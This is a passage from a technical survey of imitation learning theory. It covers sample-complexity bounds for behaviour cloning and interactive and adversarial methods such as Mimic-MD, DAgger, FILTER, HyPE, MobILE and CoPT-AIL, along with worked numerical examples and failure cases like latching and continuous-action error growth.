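For stochastic experts, Rajaraman and colleagues analyse Mimic-Emp, which copies the recorded action frequencies and acts at random in states without data. Estimating action probabilities takes more data than identifying a single action, but Mimic-Emp's errors in the frequencies cancel on average. For example, a driver who takes the shorter of two routes on 90% of trips may take it on eight or all ten of ten recorded trips, but a learner that copies the recorded frequency has the right expected travel time, averaged over possible recordings. Only states without data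 add to the expected gap, which is of order $SH^2\log N/N$.

### Using known dynamics

For a learner that also knows the transition function, Rajaraman and colleagues designed Mimic-MD, which assumes a deterministic expert and combines cloning with matching the expert's visits:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Copy the expert's action wherever the first half shows one.
3. In the second half, find the trajectories that reach a state missing from the first half. Count how often they visit each state-action pair at each step from then on.
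4. Among all policies that satisfy step 2, choose the one whose own visits, computed from the transition function, come closest to these counts.

Its gap is of order $\min\{H\sqrt{S/N},\;SH^{3/2}/N\}$. The first term is what ordinary matching of visits would give, with an error of about $\sqrt{S/N}$ at each of $H$ steps. The second term is smaller when there is plenty of data, because only about a fraction $SH/N$ of trajectories reach an uncovered state. The error per step is then about $\sqrt{S\cdot(SH/N)/N}=S\sqrt H/N$, which adds up to $SH^{3/2}/N$ over $H$ steps. Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that ordinary matching can't achieve this faster rate, since it may choose a different action even where the expert's action is known.

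The 2020 results are as follows, up to constant factors.

| Expert | Learner's access | Gap achieved | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Demonstrations or queries | $SH^2/N$ | $SH^2/N$ |
| Deterministic | Demonstrations and dynamics | $\min\{H\sqrt{S/N},\,SH^{3/2}/N\}$ | $SH/N$ |
| Stochastic | Demonstrations or queries | $SH^2\log N/N$ | $SH^2/N$ |
| Stochastic | Demonstrations and dynamics | $SH^2\log N/N$ | $SH/N$ |

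For 20 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations from a deterministic expert, the rates are 20 for cloning and 2 for Mimic-MD. The lower bound for known dynamics comes from a task in which the agent stays in its starting state throughout. If no demonstration began in that state, the learner can't work out the right action from the dynamics and may incur a cost at all $H$ steps.

This left a factor of $\sqrt H$ between the best method and the lower bound. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) settled the dependence on the horizon by proving that the gap must be at least of order $H^{3/2}/N$ when there are three or more states. It also proved that Mimic-MD is computationally efficient, which was in doubt because step 4 optimises a polynomial of degree $H$. A learner that also knows the expert is optimal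 can sometimes do better, and the paper's algorithm Mimic-Mixture achieves a gap of order $1/N$ on three-state tasks where only the last step affects the total reward. If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, knowing that the expert is optimal does not improve the minimax rate.

### Whole trajectories

Bounds that grow with the number of states are useless for a learner that sees camera images, because almost every image is new. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, allow any class $\Pi$ of policies, such as all neural networks of a given design. Their main assumption, called realizability, is that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. For simplicity they take $\Pi$ to be finite, with $|\Pi|$ members, though the analysis extends to infinite classes. Let $R$ be the largest possible total cost, which is $H$ if each step can cost up to 1.

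The learner is behaviour cloning with log loss, the usual loss for training classifiers and language models:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H}-\log\pi(a^i_t\mid s^i_t).$$

A trajectory's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same for every policy. Minimising log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable, so the analysis can treat each trajectory as a single sample, however long it is. Foster and colleagues measure the error by the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over trajectories $\tau$,

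$$D^2=\sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{P_{\hat\pi}(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_{\pi_E}(\tau)}\Big)^2\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

The squared distance $D^2$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. The proof of the bound uses the ratio of a candidate policy's probability for a demonstration to the expert's. If the candidate is at squared distance $D^2$ from the expert, the expected square root of this ratio is $1-D^2/2$. Over $N$ independent demonstrations it becomes $(1-D^2/2)^N\le e^{-ND^2/2}$, so by Markov's inequality the candidate fits the data at least as well as the expert's policy with probability at most $e^{-ND^2/2}$. Summing over the $|\Pi|$ candidates shows that, with probability $1-\delta$, every candidate farther away than the bound fits worse than the expert's policy and is not selected.

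For a deterministic expert, let $p$ be the probability that the learner's trajectory contains at least one action the expert would not have taken. The expert never produces such trajectories, so they alone contribute $p$ to $D^2$, and therefore $p\le D^2$. Every other trajectory is at most as likely under the learner as under the expert, so these trajectories add no more to the learner's expected cost than to the expert's. The rest cost at most $R$ each. It follows that

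$$J_c(\hat\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\;\le\;R\,p\;\le\;\frac{2R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

Foster and colleagues state the result with looser constants, as $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/N$.

With $H=R=100$, $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)=20$, $N=1{,}000$ and constants ignored, the older analysis bounds the error rate per step by $20/1{,}000=2\%$. Multiplying this by $RH$ gives a bound of 200 on the gap, which is above the maximum cost of 100. The new bound is 2. The older bound is high because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. A deterministic policy that made two mistakes in every 100-step trajectory, as a 2% error rate allows, would have disagreed with practically every demonstration. A policy can match all the demonstrations only if its mistakes are confined to about 2% of trajectories.

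A learner can get a guarantee of the same order without log loss if $\Pi$ contains only deterministic policies, including the expert's, and the learner finds one that makes no mistakes on the demonstrations. Log loss is more robust when training is imperfect. An optimisation error of $\varepsilon$ adds about $R\varepsilon$ to the gap under log loss, but can add $RH\varepsilon$ when the learner counts mistakes. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), neither loss is enough for a deterministic expert with continuous actions, such as exact steering angles. The gap can also regain a factor of $H$ if realizability fails.

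### One policy for every step

The new bound is linear in the horizon $H$ only if $\log|\Pi|$ doesn't grow with $H$. $\log|\Pi|$ stays fixed when policies use the same parameters at every step, as most neural network policies do. With 20 states, 4 actions and 100 steps, $\log|\Pi|\approx28$ for deterministic policies that use one rule throughout, and $\log|\Pi|\approx2{,}800$ if the rule can change at each step. Ignoring constants and $\delta$, reaching a gap of 1 takes about 2,800 demonstrations in the first case and 280,000 in the second. The bound therefore grows as $H^2$ in the second case, which Rajaraman and colleagues studied.

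DAgger can help there. With log loss and separate rules, its gap is about $u\log|\Pi|/N$, where $u$ bounds the cost of a single mistake. For $u=1$, it needs about 2,800 episodes instead of 280,000. With a single shared rule, its bound is $uH\log|\Pi|/N$, which is better than cloning's only if $u$ is below 1.

Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can improve on this linear rate for every class of policies. In their example, an agent starts in either a common state or a rare one and stays there for the whole trajectory. Two candidate experts act identically in the common state but differently in the rare one, where each wrong action adds 1 to the total cost. If the agent starts in the rare state with probability $1/N$, there is a 37% chance that none of the $N$ demonstrations starts there. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess adds $H$ to the cost of any trajectory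 that starts in that state. Its expected gap is about $0.18H/N$. An interactive learner has the same problem because it can't choose where it starts, even if it knows the dynamics and could correct any mistake at the next step.

Interaction can still help a lot on some tasks, for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task where the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule but the second is easy to learn. A learner with only recordings has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can make a poor first move and learn to correct it. In another example, the learner can visit a state the expert never enters and ask the expert a question there whose answer identifies its whole policy. DAgger misses this opportunity because it doesn't deliberately explore. Foster and colleagues admit these examples are somewhat contrived.

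### When the expert acts at random

One observation can reveal a deterministic expert's choice in a given state, but distinguishing a 50% preference from a 51% one takes thousands of observations. In the 100-step road-and-ditch task, suppose the expert tosses a coin at the first step to decide whether to drift, and always steers afterwards. Drifting at the first step has a cost of 99. In 1,000 demonstrations, the recorded frequency of drifting will typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, which changes the learner's expected cost by about 1.6.

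For general experts, Foster and colleagues prove a gap of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{R\log N\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\big(V^{\pi_E}(s_t)-Q^{\pi_E}(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\Big].$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the total cost. It is zero for a deterministic expert and at most $R^2$. If $R=H$ and the variance is as large as possible, the first term is $H\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N}$. In the numerical example above, this is about 14 instead of 2, and reducing it to 2 would take 50,000 demonstrations. In this case, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap grows with $H^2$, even with one shared policy.

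A matching lower bound shows that this can't be avoided in general. For any method, with or without interaction, there is a task on which the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{\sigma^2/N}$ with probability at least 1/8. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also gives a lower bound of order $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations for a gap of $\varepsilon$ when the learner can practise in the environment.

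Mimic-Emp's faster rate of $1/N$ is consistent with this because it applies to the expected gap, in which recordings that make the learner too careless offset recordings that make it too careful. A user has only one set of recordings, and the coin-tossing example shows that it will usually be off by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. Foster and colleagues think even the faster average rate is specific to small, finite state spaces.

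The dependence on the horizon becomes linear again if no single action can change the expected total cost by much, for better or worse. If the limit on this change is $\tilde\mu$, then $\sigma^2\le\tilde\mu^2H$. With $\tilde\mu=1$, the first term in the numerical example falls from 14 to about 1.4.

All these bounds compare the learner with the expert as recorded, including any mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues set a higher standard. The learner must match the clean expert, even though a known random process corrupts each recorded action with probability $\eta$. Cloning can then need about $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ times as many demonstrations. At $\eta=5\%$ and $H=100$ this factor is about 190, because fewer than 1% of recordings are free of corrupted actions. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth. A learner that questions the noisy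 expert can act without noise and ask about the states it reaches. If the clean expert is deterministic, the factor is then about $(1-\eta)^{-2}$, or 1.1 at the same $\eta$.

### Experiments with longer horizons

Foster and colleagues trained cloned policies with log loss on tasks of different lengths. Each learner had the same network design as its expert, which ensured realizability, and the experts in the first two tasks below always took their most likely action. Foster and colleagues also scaled the rewards to keep the expert's average total at 1. Under this scaling, the theory for deterministic experts predicts that the gap won't depend on the horizon if the policy doesn't get harder to learn as the horizon grows.

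Experiments varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, and in BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots down enemies. With the same number of demonstrations, the gap was largely independent of the horizon in Walker2d and shrank slightly with longer horizons in BeamRider. It may have shrunk because longer demonstrations contain more state-action pairs.

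The language task was to complete a sequence of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. Both expert and learner were small GPT-2-style transformers, and the reward was 1 for a valid sequence and 0 otherwise. The gap did grow with the horizon in this task. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex, which makes the supervised learning problem harder. The size of the expert's network weights, a rough measure of complexity, also increased with the horizon. In a simple driving game, both the gap and this measure grew only slightly.

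These results fit the theory, but the bracket task shows that even a policy with shared parameters can need more demonstrations as the horizon grows. The experiments also don't show that log loss caused the good results, since squared error did about as well on Walker2d and the driving game. Training with squared error failed altogether in BeamRider, perhaps because of numerical problems or poor tuning.

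## Cheaper planning and exploration, from 2021

Behaviour cloning learns without interacting with the environment. Reward-based methods can need fewer demonstrations, but they have to run a policy in the environment to find out which states it reaches. GAIL, for example, took millions of simulated steps to learn from a few demonstrations. Since 2021, researchers have tried to reduce this interaction and to prove how much is enough.

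### A tree with a million leaves

Suppose an agent turns left or right 20 times and ends at one of the 1,048,576 leaves of a binary tree. The expert always turns left, and only the leftmost leaf has a reward. The learner considers every reward function that is 1 at one leaf and 0 elsewhere. To find the best policy for one of these functions by reinforcement learning, the learner has to try leaves one at a time, starting from the top of the tree each time, which takes about 524,000 episodes on average. It has to repeat this search whenever it guesses a different reward function.

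Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, use such a tree to prove that standard IRL can need a number of steps that grows as $A^H$, where $A$ is the number of actions, even to get within half of the best possible total. Cloning would solve the same task from one demonstration by copying its 20 left turns. Standard IRL takes so many steps because it uses the demonstrations only to choose the reward, not to search for a policy.

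### Starting where the expert has been

Swamy and colleagues start the practice runs from states in the demonstrations. Their algorithm MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming) trains a separate policy for each step, working backwards from the last. For each step $t$ it does the following:

1. Put the simulator in a state that the expert reached at step $t$.
2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps.
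3. After many such runs, choose the policy for step $t$ that compares best with the expert under the worst-case reward.

On the tree, the first runs start one turn above the leftmost leaf, where there are only two actions to try. Two tries at each of 20 levels make 40 in total.

In general, training each policy to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $H^3A^2\log(|\Pi||\mathcal C|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ environment steps, where $\Pi$ is the class of policies and $\mathcal C$ the class of costs or rewards. Doubling the horizon squares the number of leaves but multiplies this bound by about 8, or by 16 over all $H$ policies. The bound is loose, though. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 20 levels, it comes to 64 million steps over all policies, even without constants and the logarithm, while trying every leaf takes 21 million.

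Resets also weaken the guarantee. The performance gap is at most $H$ times the average training error in ordinary IRL, but the factor is $H^2$ with expert resets. In the 100-step road-and-ditch task, a policy that drifts with probability 10% at the first step and never afterwards has an expected cost of 9.9. If practice runs start at random points in the demonstrations, only one in 100 starts at the first step, so this serious flaw produces an average training loss of only about 0.1 per run, or 0.001 per step.

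MMDP can still do better than cloning because it learns from practice runs that include the effects of later mistakes. Suppose a car drives on a three-lane road, the expert stays in the middle, and only the bottom lane is costly. The policy for the second step wrongly moves down on 10% of runs, and the later policies go straight. A cloned policy copies the expert at the first step, so the car ends up in the bottom lane on those runs. MMDP learns to move up first, so the later mistake only takes the car back to the middle.

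For long tasks, Swamy and colleagues train a single policy instead of one per step. Their practical method, FILTER, starts some runs from states the expert visited and the rest from the usual starting state, aiming for both faster exploration and smaller compounding errors. They can't prove that training on this mixture achieves both.

They tested FILTER with 25 demonstrations on simulated walking robots, and also on a four-legged robot in a large maze. In the walking tasks, they sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. FILTER outperformed cloning and an improved version of GAIL on four of five tasks. Starting half the runs from expert states worked best for walking, and starting all of them there worked best in the maze. The method requires a simulator that can start from any state, because a real robot can't be reset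 to the middle of a stride.

### Mixing in the expert's data

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid resets by asking less of the planner. Let $c_1,\dots,c_T$ be the guessed costs and $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ the policies that the learner finds for them. If the true cost $c$ is in the class and the rule for choosing costs has no regret, then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_c(\pi_t)-J_c(\pi_E)\big]\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_{c_t}(\pi_t)-J_{c_t}(\pi_E)\big]+\rho_T,$$

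where $\rho_T$ tends to zero. The left-hand side is the true performance gap of a random mixture of the policies. The right-hand side compares each policy with the expert, and the best possible policy for $c_t$ doesn't appear in it. If a guessed reward pays 1 at the expert's leaf and 2 at some other leaf, the learner can settle for the expert's leaf without searching for the better one.

The algorithm HyPE (hybrid policy emulation) repeatedly updates the reward, runs the learner, and trains a $Q$ function on a mixture of the learner's and the expert's transitions. The expert's data include good states, so the learner doesn't have to find them by chance. With $M$ planning iterations per reward, the error from planning shrinks as $H^2/\sqrt M$, but only under strong assumptions about the environment and the class of $Q$ functions. A second algorithm, HyPER, learns a model of the dynamics from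 the mixed data and then resets to expert states inside that model. Its bound includes $H^2$ times the square root of the model's error.

Ren and colleagues compared the methods on simulated walking robots with 64 demonstrations and random disturbances. HyPE and HyPER learned fastest, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. HyPER ran for only 150,000 steps, while the others ran for a million. HyPE and HyPER probably learned faster than FILTER because they use the expert's actions as well as its states. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports that adding expert data to the learner's stored experience speeds up training considerably. On four robot tasks, this method reached 90% of the expert's performance after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps.

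On the harder maze task, the earlier interactive methods, including FILTER, scored zero, and HyPE did worse than cloning unless it could also reset the real environment. Without such resets, HyPER beat cloning, and it reached cloning's score with about a tenth of the practice that HyPE needed with resets. FILTER's good maze results in 2023 had relied on mixing in expert data, a step the 2023 paper didn't mention.

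### Exploration with a guarantee

Another line of research counts every episode that a learner needs when it starts without knowing the dynamics and can't reset to chosen states. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, gave an algorithm for finite state spaces that never solves a full planning problem. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and update the estimated transition probabilities.
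2. Compute $Q_k(s,a)$ for the current policy and cost, after subtracting a bonus from the cost of rarely visited state-action pairs.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{-\eta Q_k(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale.
4. Raise the cost of pairs that the learner visits more than the expert, and lower the cost of those it visits less.

The bonus makes unfamiliar actions look cheap, so the learner tries them. Averaged over $K$ episodes, the gap is of order

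$$\sqrt{\frac{H^4S^2A}{K}}+\sqrt{\frac{H^3SA}{N}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $N$ the number of demonstrations. More practice can't reduce the second term, which comes from estimating the expert's visits. With 20 states, 4 actions and 100 steps, a gap of 10 takes about 800,000 demonstrations and 1.6 billion episodes, ignoring constants. Cloning's bound for a deterministic expert is about 20,000 demonstrations and no practice. These are upper bounds, so they don't show that the method needs this much data, but they don't establish a saving either. The tree also remains out of reach, because it has about two million states.

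In a small finite environment, Shani and colleagues found that exploration bonuses improved performance during learning, regardless of the number of demonstrations. With ten demonstrations on simulated robots, a neural-network version outperformed GAIL. Costs that were linear in the state features did almost as well as neural-network costs, although linear costs had failed on several robots in the original GAIL experiments.

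*Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, so that its bounds don't grow with the number of states.

### Demonstrations without actions

*MobILE* (Kidambi, Chang and Sun, 2021) studies imitation from observation, where the learner sees the expert's states but not its actions, as in a dashcam video that shows where a car went but not what the driver did with the controls. The learner fits a model of the dynamics to its own practice runs. It then looks for a policy whose predicted states match the expert's, with a bonus for actions whose outcomes the model can't yet predict well. In practice, the bonus is the disagreement between two neural networks trained on the same data. The true cost must depend only on the states, since the recordings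 don't show which of two actions with the same effect the expert preferred.

The problem is harder when the recordings leave out the expert's actions. Suppose an expert pulls one of $A$ levers, each of which turns on a green light with a different probability. The recordings show how often the light comes on, but not which lever the expert pulled. Even with unlimited recordings, the learner has to find the lever by trial and error. Kidambi and colleagues prove that the average gap over $T$ episodes is then at least of order $\sqrt{A/T}$. With 1,000 levers, an average gap of 0.1 takes on the order of 100,000 episodes, whereas a learner that sees the actions can copy them.

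On five simulated control tasks, MobILE matched or beat cloning and GAIL, even though both used the expert's actions. Without the bonus, MobILE learned more slowly or failed. Cloning had an advantage on these tasks because the dynamics were deterministic. When Kidambi and colleagues added randomness to a pole-balancing task, cloning did poorly but MobILE succeeded.

### What practice can save

Two later algorithms allow general classes of functions, such as neural networks. OPT-AIL (2024) learns value functions and explores where they might be too pessimistic. MB-AIL, from *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, learns the dynamics instead. It keeps every transition model that explains the practice data nearly as well as the best one, then chooses the policy and model pair with the highest predicted reward. The policy is good if that prediction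 is right, and otherwise the next episode provides evidence against the model.

The table gives the number of demonstrations and practice episodes needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ when each step costs at most 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Setting | Demonstrations | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online apprenticeship learning | Finite | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
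| Liu and colleagues | Linear features | $H^3d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| MobILE | Finite, states only | $H^2\log\lvert\mathcal C\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| OPT-AIL | General | $H^2\log\lvert\mathcal C\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4d\log(\lvert\mathcal C\rvert\lvert\mathcal Q\rvert)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| MB-AIL | General | $\sigma_E^2\log\lvert\mathcal C\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2d\log\lvert\mathcal P\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |

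$\mathcal Q$ is the class of value functions and $\mathcal P$ the class of transition models. In the last two rows, $d$ is roughly the number of state-action pairs a learner may have to try before it can predict the rest. The variances $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma^2$ measure how much the total cost varies from one trajectory to the next, for the expert and the learner respectively. They are at most $H^2$ and shrink as the policies and the environment become more predictable. MB-AIL also assumes the dynamics are the same at every step, which Shani and colleagues don't.

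Cloning a random expert takes on the order of $\sigma^2\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, where $\sigma^2$ measures only the variance from the expert's own random choices. The main difference is between $\log|\Pi|$ and $\log|\mathcal C|$. A policy depends on both the goal and the dynamics. MB-AIL learns the goal from demonstrations and the dynamics from practice, so it needs fewer demonstrations when the goal is much simpler than the behaviour. If $\log|\mathcal C|$ is 10, $\log|\Pi|$ is 1,000 and the variances are equal, MB-AIL needs a hundredth as many demonstrations as cloning. But for a deterministic driver in random traffic, the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term disappears from cloning's bound. It remains in MB-AIL's because traffic makes the driver's total cost vary.

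The same paper proves that some tasks require on the order of $\sigma^2(\log|\mathcal P|)^2e^{-N}/\varepsilon^2$ practice episodes. With ten demonstrations, $e^{-N}$ is already below 0.00005, so the claim that MB-AIL needs almost as few practice episodes as possible applies only when demonstrations are very scarce.

### Faster rates for a different objective

In all these bounds, halving the error takes four times as much data. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved that doubling the data is enough if two penalties are part of the objective. Their method, dually regularised adversarial imitation learning, looks for a reward $r$ that maximises, and a policy $\pi$ that minimises,

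$$J^\tau_r(\pi_E)-J^\tau_r(\pi)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\omega\,\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\big[r_t^2\big]+(1-\omega)\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[r_t^2\big]\Big].$$

Here $J^\tau_r$ is the expected total reward minus $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, which might be a cloned policy or a uniformly random one. This penalty discourages the learner from moving far from the reference. The other penalty, with weight $\alpha$, discourages large rewards, and $\omega$ divides it between the expert's visits and the learner's. Each round has these steps:

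1. Fit $Q$ to all past transitions by regression, from the last step back to the first, using the current reward adjusted for the learner's share of the penalty.
2. Add a bonus to $Q$ for state-action pairs unlike those in the data.
3. Choose each action with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, and run this policy for one episode.
4. Take a limited step in the reward towards what the expert visits more than the learner.

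After $K$ rounds, the learner returns a random mixture of its policies. For fixed penalties and function classes of limited complexity, the remaining error in the regularised objective is of order $1/K+1/N$, even if the expert's policy is stochastic.

The penalties help because they curve the objective, so a small estimation error near the solution causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. Suppose a soft-optimal driver takes the shorter of two routes on 90% of trips. With an entropy weight of 1, misjudging the difference between the routes by 0.1 lowers the regularised total by about 0.00045, and doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

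However, the bound doesn't directly limit the plain performance gap. Suppose a driver always chooses the shorter route, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a reference policy chooses each route half the time. With $\alpha=\tau=1$ and $\omega=\frac12$, the exact solution still takes the longer route on about 26% of trips. The regularised error is zero, but the learner is clearly worse than the driver. Reducing $\tau$ to 0.1 cuts this to about 1 trip in 1,800, but it also makes the planning part of the practice bound ten times larger. If $\tau$ has to shrink in proportion to the target $\varepsilon$, the practice bound goes back to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't contradict the slower lower bounds for ordinary imitation.

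### Pretraining the reward as well

Since cloning takes no practice, a cloned policy seems an obvious starting point for adversarial training. Orsini and colleagues found in 2021 that it helped little. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, published in June 2026, trace the problem to the first guessed cost $c_1$. Their bound on the gap after $K$ rounds contains the term

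$$\frac1K\Big[\big(J_c(\pi_1)-J_c(\pi_E)\big)-\big(J_{c_1}(\pi_1)-J_{c_1}(\pi_E)\big)\Big],$$

which measures how badly $c_1$ misjudges the difference between the starting policy $\pi_1$ and the expert. Cloning improves $\pi_1$, but with a random $c_1$ this term can stay large, especially early in training when $K$ is small.

The algorithm, CoPT-AIL, sets the first cost to $-\log\pi_1(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_1$ is the cloned policy. For a soft-optimal expert, $\log\pi_E$ is the true reward with potential shaping added. Shaping doesn't change the difference between two policies' total rewards, so the learner doesn't need the unshaped reward at this stage. A single run of supervised learning therefore supplies both the initial policy and the initial cost.

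With this starting cost, the troublesome term is at most of order $C\,SAH^2/(KN)$. Here $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the cloned policy visits a state to how often the expert does. It can be very large if the cloned policy often enters states that the expert hardly ever visits, which is also when cloning does badly. The theorem covers only finite state spaces and assumes the learner can calculate action values exactly. Pretraining doesn't remove the need for demonstrations, because the full bound also includes a term of order $\sqrt{SAH^2/N}$ that more practice doesn't reduce.

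Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks against cloning, IQ-Learn, FILTER, HyPE and two other methods. It learned at least as fast as the best of them on every task, and on four tasks it came close to the expert's performance with far fewer steps. Pretraining only the policy gave about the same learning speed as no pretraining and made training unstable on two tasks, which is consistent with the theory. Each result comes from only three runs, and the comparison didn't include HyPER, which had needed less practice than HyPE in the 2024 experiments.

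## Continuous actions and learners weaker than the expert, from 2022

The best bound for behaviour cloning grows only linearly with the horizon, but it assumes that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. That assumption fails if the expert sees something that the learner doesn't, or if the learner's network is too small to reproduce the expert's choices. The bound also doesn't help when actions are continuous, such as steering angles.

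### When the expert knows more

A driver who knows that the brakes are weak will brake early. Recordings of the driver show the early braking but not the reason. A learner could still work out the reason during a trip from how slowly the car responds. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) asked when a learner can use its history this way. In their model, a hidden context is drawn at random at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. The expert sees the context, but the learner sees only past states and actions.

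The test problem has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. Each pull produces a "right" or "wrong" signal, which is sometimes false. Suppose 30% of signals are false, and the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and otherwise picks another at random. In recordings of the expert, past pulls are strong evidence of which lever is correct, so a cloned policy learns to rely on them. But when the policy acts alone, the past pulls are its own guesses, which are weaker evidence.

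Suppose the cloned policy starts by pulling lever 1 at random and the signal is "wrong". An expert would pull lever 1 with probability 0.9 if it were correct and 0.025 if another lever were, so the pull favours lever 1 over each alternative by 36 to 1. The signal favours each alternative over lever 1, but only by 0.7 to 0.3. Together they give odds of about 15 to 1 for lever 1 over each alternative, so the cloned policy raises the probability that lever 1 is correct from 20% to 79%. A learner that treats the pull as its own guess uses only the signal and lowers the probability to 10%.

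Swamy and colleagues call the resulting repetition latching. In one setting, cloning was still pulling its first lever after 2,000 steps and was right only a fifth of the time. A learner trained on its own behaviour matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information. Cloning sometimes worked, but small changes in the noise levels could make it fail. In the example above, it recovers from a wrong first guess only if fewer than about 2% of signals are false. If the expert pulls the correct lever only 60% of the time, this limit rises to about 10%, because a worse expert's choices are weaker evidence of which lever is correct.

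History therefore helps a learner that practises in the environment or asks the expert about its own trajectories. Over a long episode, such a learner's average reward approaches the expert's if the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes do no lasting damage. The guarantee doesn't cover a learner that crashes before it discovers that the brakes are weak. On simulated control tasks, history helped these learners but made cloning worse, much as the previous action did in the causal confusion experiments. The guarantee also requires the context to stay fixed. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats this setting as a special case and lets the hidden variable change during an episode.

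### Exponential errors with continuous actions

The linear bound for a deterministic expert depends on the probability that the learner ever takes a different action from the expert. With continuous actions, this probability can be 1 even when the learner copies the expert very closely. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of learning a curve of limited steepness from $n$ exact points. The learner can reduce its typical error to about $1/n$, but in the worst case it is never exactly right between the points.

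What matters then is whether tiny errors stay tiny. A natural safeguard is to require stable dynamics, in which the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this isn't enough. They construct a family of tasks in which the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable both with the expert in control and with no control at all. Some algorithm can predict the expert's actions on the expert's own states to within about $\varepsilon_n$ after $n$ demonstrations. Yet for any algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, some task in the family has

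$$J_c(\hat\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\;\ge\;C\,\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the learner's policy can be. Over 100 steps, the factor $1.05^H$ is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000.

A policy is simple here if it is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and has randomness that doesn't vary with the state. The bound also assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics and can't practise or ask the expert questions. It applies to any algorithm within those limits, including inverse reinforcement learning from recordings, and holds even if the learner knows the cost.

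### Two stable systems that need opposite responses

The heart of the proof is a pair of systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has a state with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the policy chooses two controls, $u$ and $v$. One version of the pair is

| | Next $x$ | Next $y$ | Expert's $u$ | Expert's $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | $1.5x+0.75y+u$ | $-0.75x+v$ | $-1.5x-0.75y$ | $0.75x$ |
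| System 2 | $-0.875x+0.75y+u$ | $v$ | $0.875x-0.75y$ | $0$ |

Each expert brings its system to zero in a single step, and both systems also converge to zero without control input. If every demonstration starts with $x=0$, both experts choose $u=-0.75y$ and $v=0$, and $x$ remains zero. A learner therefore cannot tell from any number of demonstrations which system produced them or how the expert would respond to a nonzero $x$.

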